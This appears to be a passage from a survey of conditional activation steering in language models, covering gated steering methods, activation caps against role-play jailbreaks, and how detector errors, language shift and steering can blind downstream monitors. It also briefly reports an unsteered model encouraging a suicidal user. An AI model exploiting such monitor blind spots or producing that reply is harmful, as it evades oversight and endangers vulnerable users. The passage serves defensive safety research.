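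Suppose three coordinates have averages of (2, 1, 0.1) in toxic text and (0, 0, 0) in other text, all with a standard deviation of 1. The mean-difference vector pointing away from toxicity is (−2, −1, −0.1). The AUROCs are 0.92, 0.76 and 0.53, so the separability gate excludes the third coordinate. For the state (1.8, 0.2, 1), the first value is closer to the toxic average and the second is closer to the non-toxic average. GAPS therefore changes only the first coordinate, adding (−2, 0, 0) to the state.

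Fereidouni and colleagues added GAPS to both CAST and DSAS, under the same limits on perplexity and MMLU loss as the DSAS comparison. They measured toxic continuations and how often a model still mentioned a concept, such as football, that steering was meant to remove. The figures for concept mentions are percentages of the rate without steering.

| Steering | Toxic, Gemma-3 4B | Toxic, Qwen-3 1.7B | Concept, Gemma-3 4B | Concept, Qwen-3 1.7B |
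|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52% | 6.42% | 100% | 100% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% | 65% | 67% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% | 49% | 61% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% | 68% | 66% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% | 53% | 59% |

GAPS improved every combination, though some gains were large and others slight. Most of the benefit came from the posterior gate, which worked better alone than with the separability gate in two of the eight settings. The researchers picked the best strength for each method from the same results they report, so every method's scores are somewhat optimistic.

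CAST beats DSAS on two of these four measures and is slightly worse on the other two, whereas DSAS beat CAST on all three models in the DSAS paper. The results may differ because this version of CAST checks its condition at every token instead of once on the prompt. Neither comparison therefore settles whether scaling the steering strength with the detector's score works better than simply turning steering on or off.

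### Caps on a component

An activation cap uses one direction both to detect a problem and to correct it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed one to keep chat models in their usual role as a helpful assistant. They had three open models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and subtracted each model's average hidden state during role-play from its average during ordinary replies. The further a hidden state lies along the resulting direction v, the more the model is behaving like its usual self.

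The cap sets a minimum τ for the component along v, which has length one:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ = 5, a state with a component of 3 moves up to 5, and a state with a component of 7 stays unchanged. Clamping would also pull the second state down to 5. A cap therefore changes a state only when its component is too low, and the change is larger the lower the component is. Luo and colleagues describe a similar version of rotation that turns a hidden state only if it already points towards the feature.

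Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap activations at several layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. These settings reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. In one conversation, when a user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, the capped model still took the role but refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

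The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the result on new tests could be slightly worse. About 40% of the harmful responses remained. The researchers did not compare capping with CAST.

The cap is also less selective than its formula suggests. Its value τ was the 25th percentile of the components in role-play and ordinary replies combined, which is close to the average for ordinary replies. If the components of ordinary replies are spread evenly around that average, the cap changes about half of them, though mostly by small amounts. Test scores stayed the same, so these changes probably did little harm.

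### How errors pass through the system

If the detector misses a condition, the model behaves as it would without steering. This may still be acceptable, because the model may refuse by itself. Let g be the share of requests on which the gate fires, r₁ the refusal rate when steering is always on, and r₀ the rate without steering. If the gate's misses are otherwise typical requests, then

refusal rate = g r₁ + (1 − g) r₀

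For harmful requests to the small Qwen model, 0.907 = g × 1 + (1 − g) × 0.458, where g is the fraction the gate caught, so g = 0.83. The gate seems to have missed about 17% of the requests, but the model refused nearly half of those anyway, so only 9% got an answer. The estimate is rough because the gate may miss subtle requests that the model also refuses less often.

In Danube 3, the same calculation gives g = 0.76. Of every 100 harmful requests, about 13 get an answer because the gate misses them and 17 because the refusal vector fails after the gate fires. A better detector would therefore fix less than half the failures.

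A missed detection can do more damage if the gate chooses between two actions. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes a method for languages with little training data. The method adds a harmfulness direction to the model's activations when a classifier rates the prompt as harmful, and removes the direction when the classifier rates it as harmless. This can reduce unnecessary refusals, but if the classifier misses a harmful prompt, the method removes the direction and may make the model more likely to answer than it would be without steering.

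A false alarm changes an answer that was already good. A cap can do this because distance from the assistant's usual state doesn't always mean danger. Lu and colleagues found that playing an angel moved models about as far from that state as playing a demon, so the cap would restrain both roles even though the demon gave more harmful responses.

Distribution shift can make such errors the norm. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, compared the average hidden states of ordinary Qwen3-32B replies in 31 languages with a cap fitted on English. Only the English average lay above the cap's threshold, so the cap would raise the average state in the other 30 languages, and by the most in languages with the least text on the web. They did not test whether the cap makes the answers worse.

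The English direction transferred better than its threshold. Yoo and colleagues steered replies to jailbreaks in nine languages, using either the English direction or one fitted in the same language. Both reduced harmful answers by similar amounts when the steering towards the assistant was strong enough. When they steered away from the assistant, the same-language direction increased harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English one did. A developer extending a gated system to a new language should therefore check the threshold before replacing the steering vector.

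### When steering changes the detector's input

If a gate reads hidden states that an earlier layer has already steered, its score depends on that steering as well as on the text. Suppose a DSAS probe gives a toxic token a score of 3, which the sigmoid turns into a gate value of g = 0.95, and a full push would lower the score by 4. The gated push lowers it by 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, to −0.8. If the next layer's probe reads the same feature, it outputs 0.31, so that layer steers much less.

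Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that this mismatch is harmless, because a state that has already moved away from toxicity needs less steering. They also trained some gates on steered states, so that training matched use. With these gates, toxicity rose from 4.0% to 5.2% on the smaller Qwen model, fell from 2.3% to 1.6% on Gemma, and stayed about the same on the larger Qwen model. The mismatch therefore did not consistently increase toxicity, but training on steered states also changed the steering itself, so the test is indirect.

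Steering's effect on a probe's readings matters more if the same probe also raises alarms. A monitor placed after the steered layers could give a harmful request a low score because steering has suppressed the feature it reads. Placing the monitor before those layers prevents this for the prompt but not fully for the reply, since each token generated under steering becomes input for the next forward pass. CAST checks only once, on the prompt, so steering can't affect the check within one reply, but a refusal stays in the conversation and can affect the check on the next message.

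### Blocking or prompting instead

If the goal is to make the model refuse, the system could instead block the request by returning a fixed message as soon as the detector fires. Lee and colleagues did not test this, but their results allow an estimate. In the small Qwen model, the refusal vector works every time the detector fires on a harmful request, so a block would do equally well. In Danube 3, where the vector often fails, a block would raise refusals of harmful requests from 70% to about 87%. It would also raise refusals of harmless requests from 1.8% to about 3.2%, because steering sometimes fails to cause a refusal when the detector fires on those. Blocking also avoids the need to tune steering strength and layers.

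Steering is more useful when the system should change the reply rather than withhold it, for example to make a continuation less toxic. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues studied, a user grew attached to Llama and then expressed suicidal thoughts. The unsteered model encouraged the user to leave the world behind, while the model with capped activations recognised signs of serious distress. A fixed refusal would have prevented the harmful reply but offered the user no support.

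A developer could also change the prompt. Lee and colleagues instructed models to answer only one category of request, but reversed conditions worked better for most categories. However, the instruction was always present. A closer comparison would add an instruction, such as "decline this request and suggest a legal alternative", only when the detector fires. Both methods would then use the same detector and miss the same requests, so the comparison would show what steering adds. Prompting is a serious alternative because it changed outputs more effectively than every steering method in AxBench.
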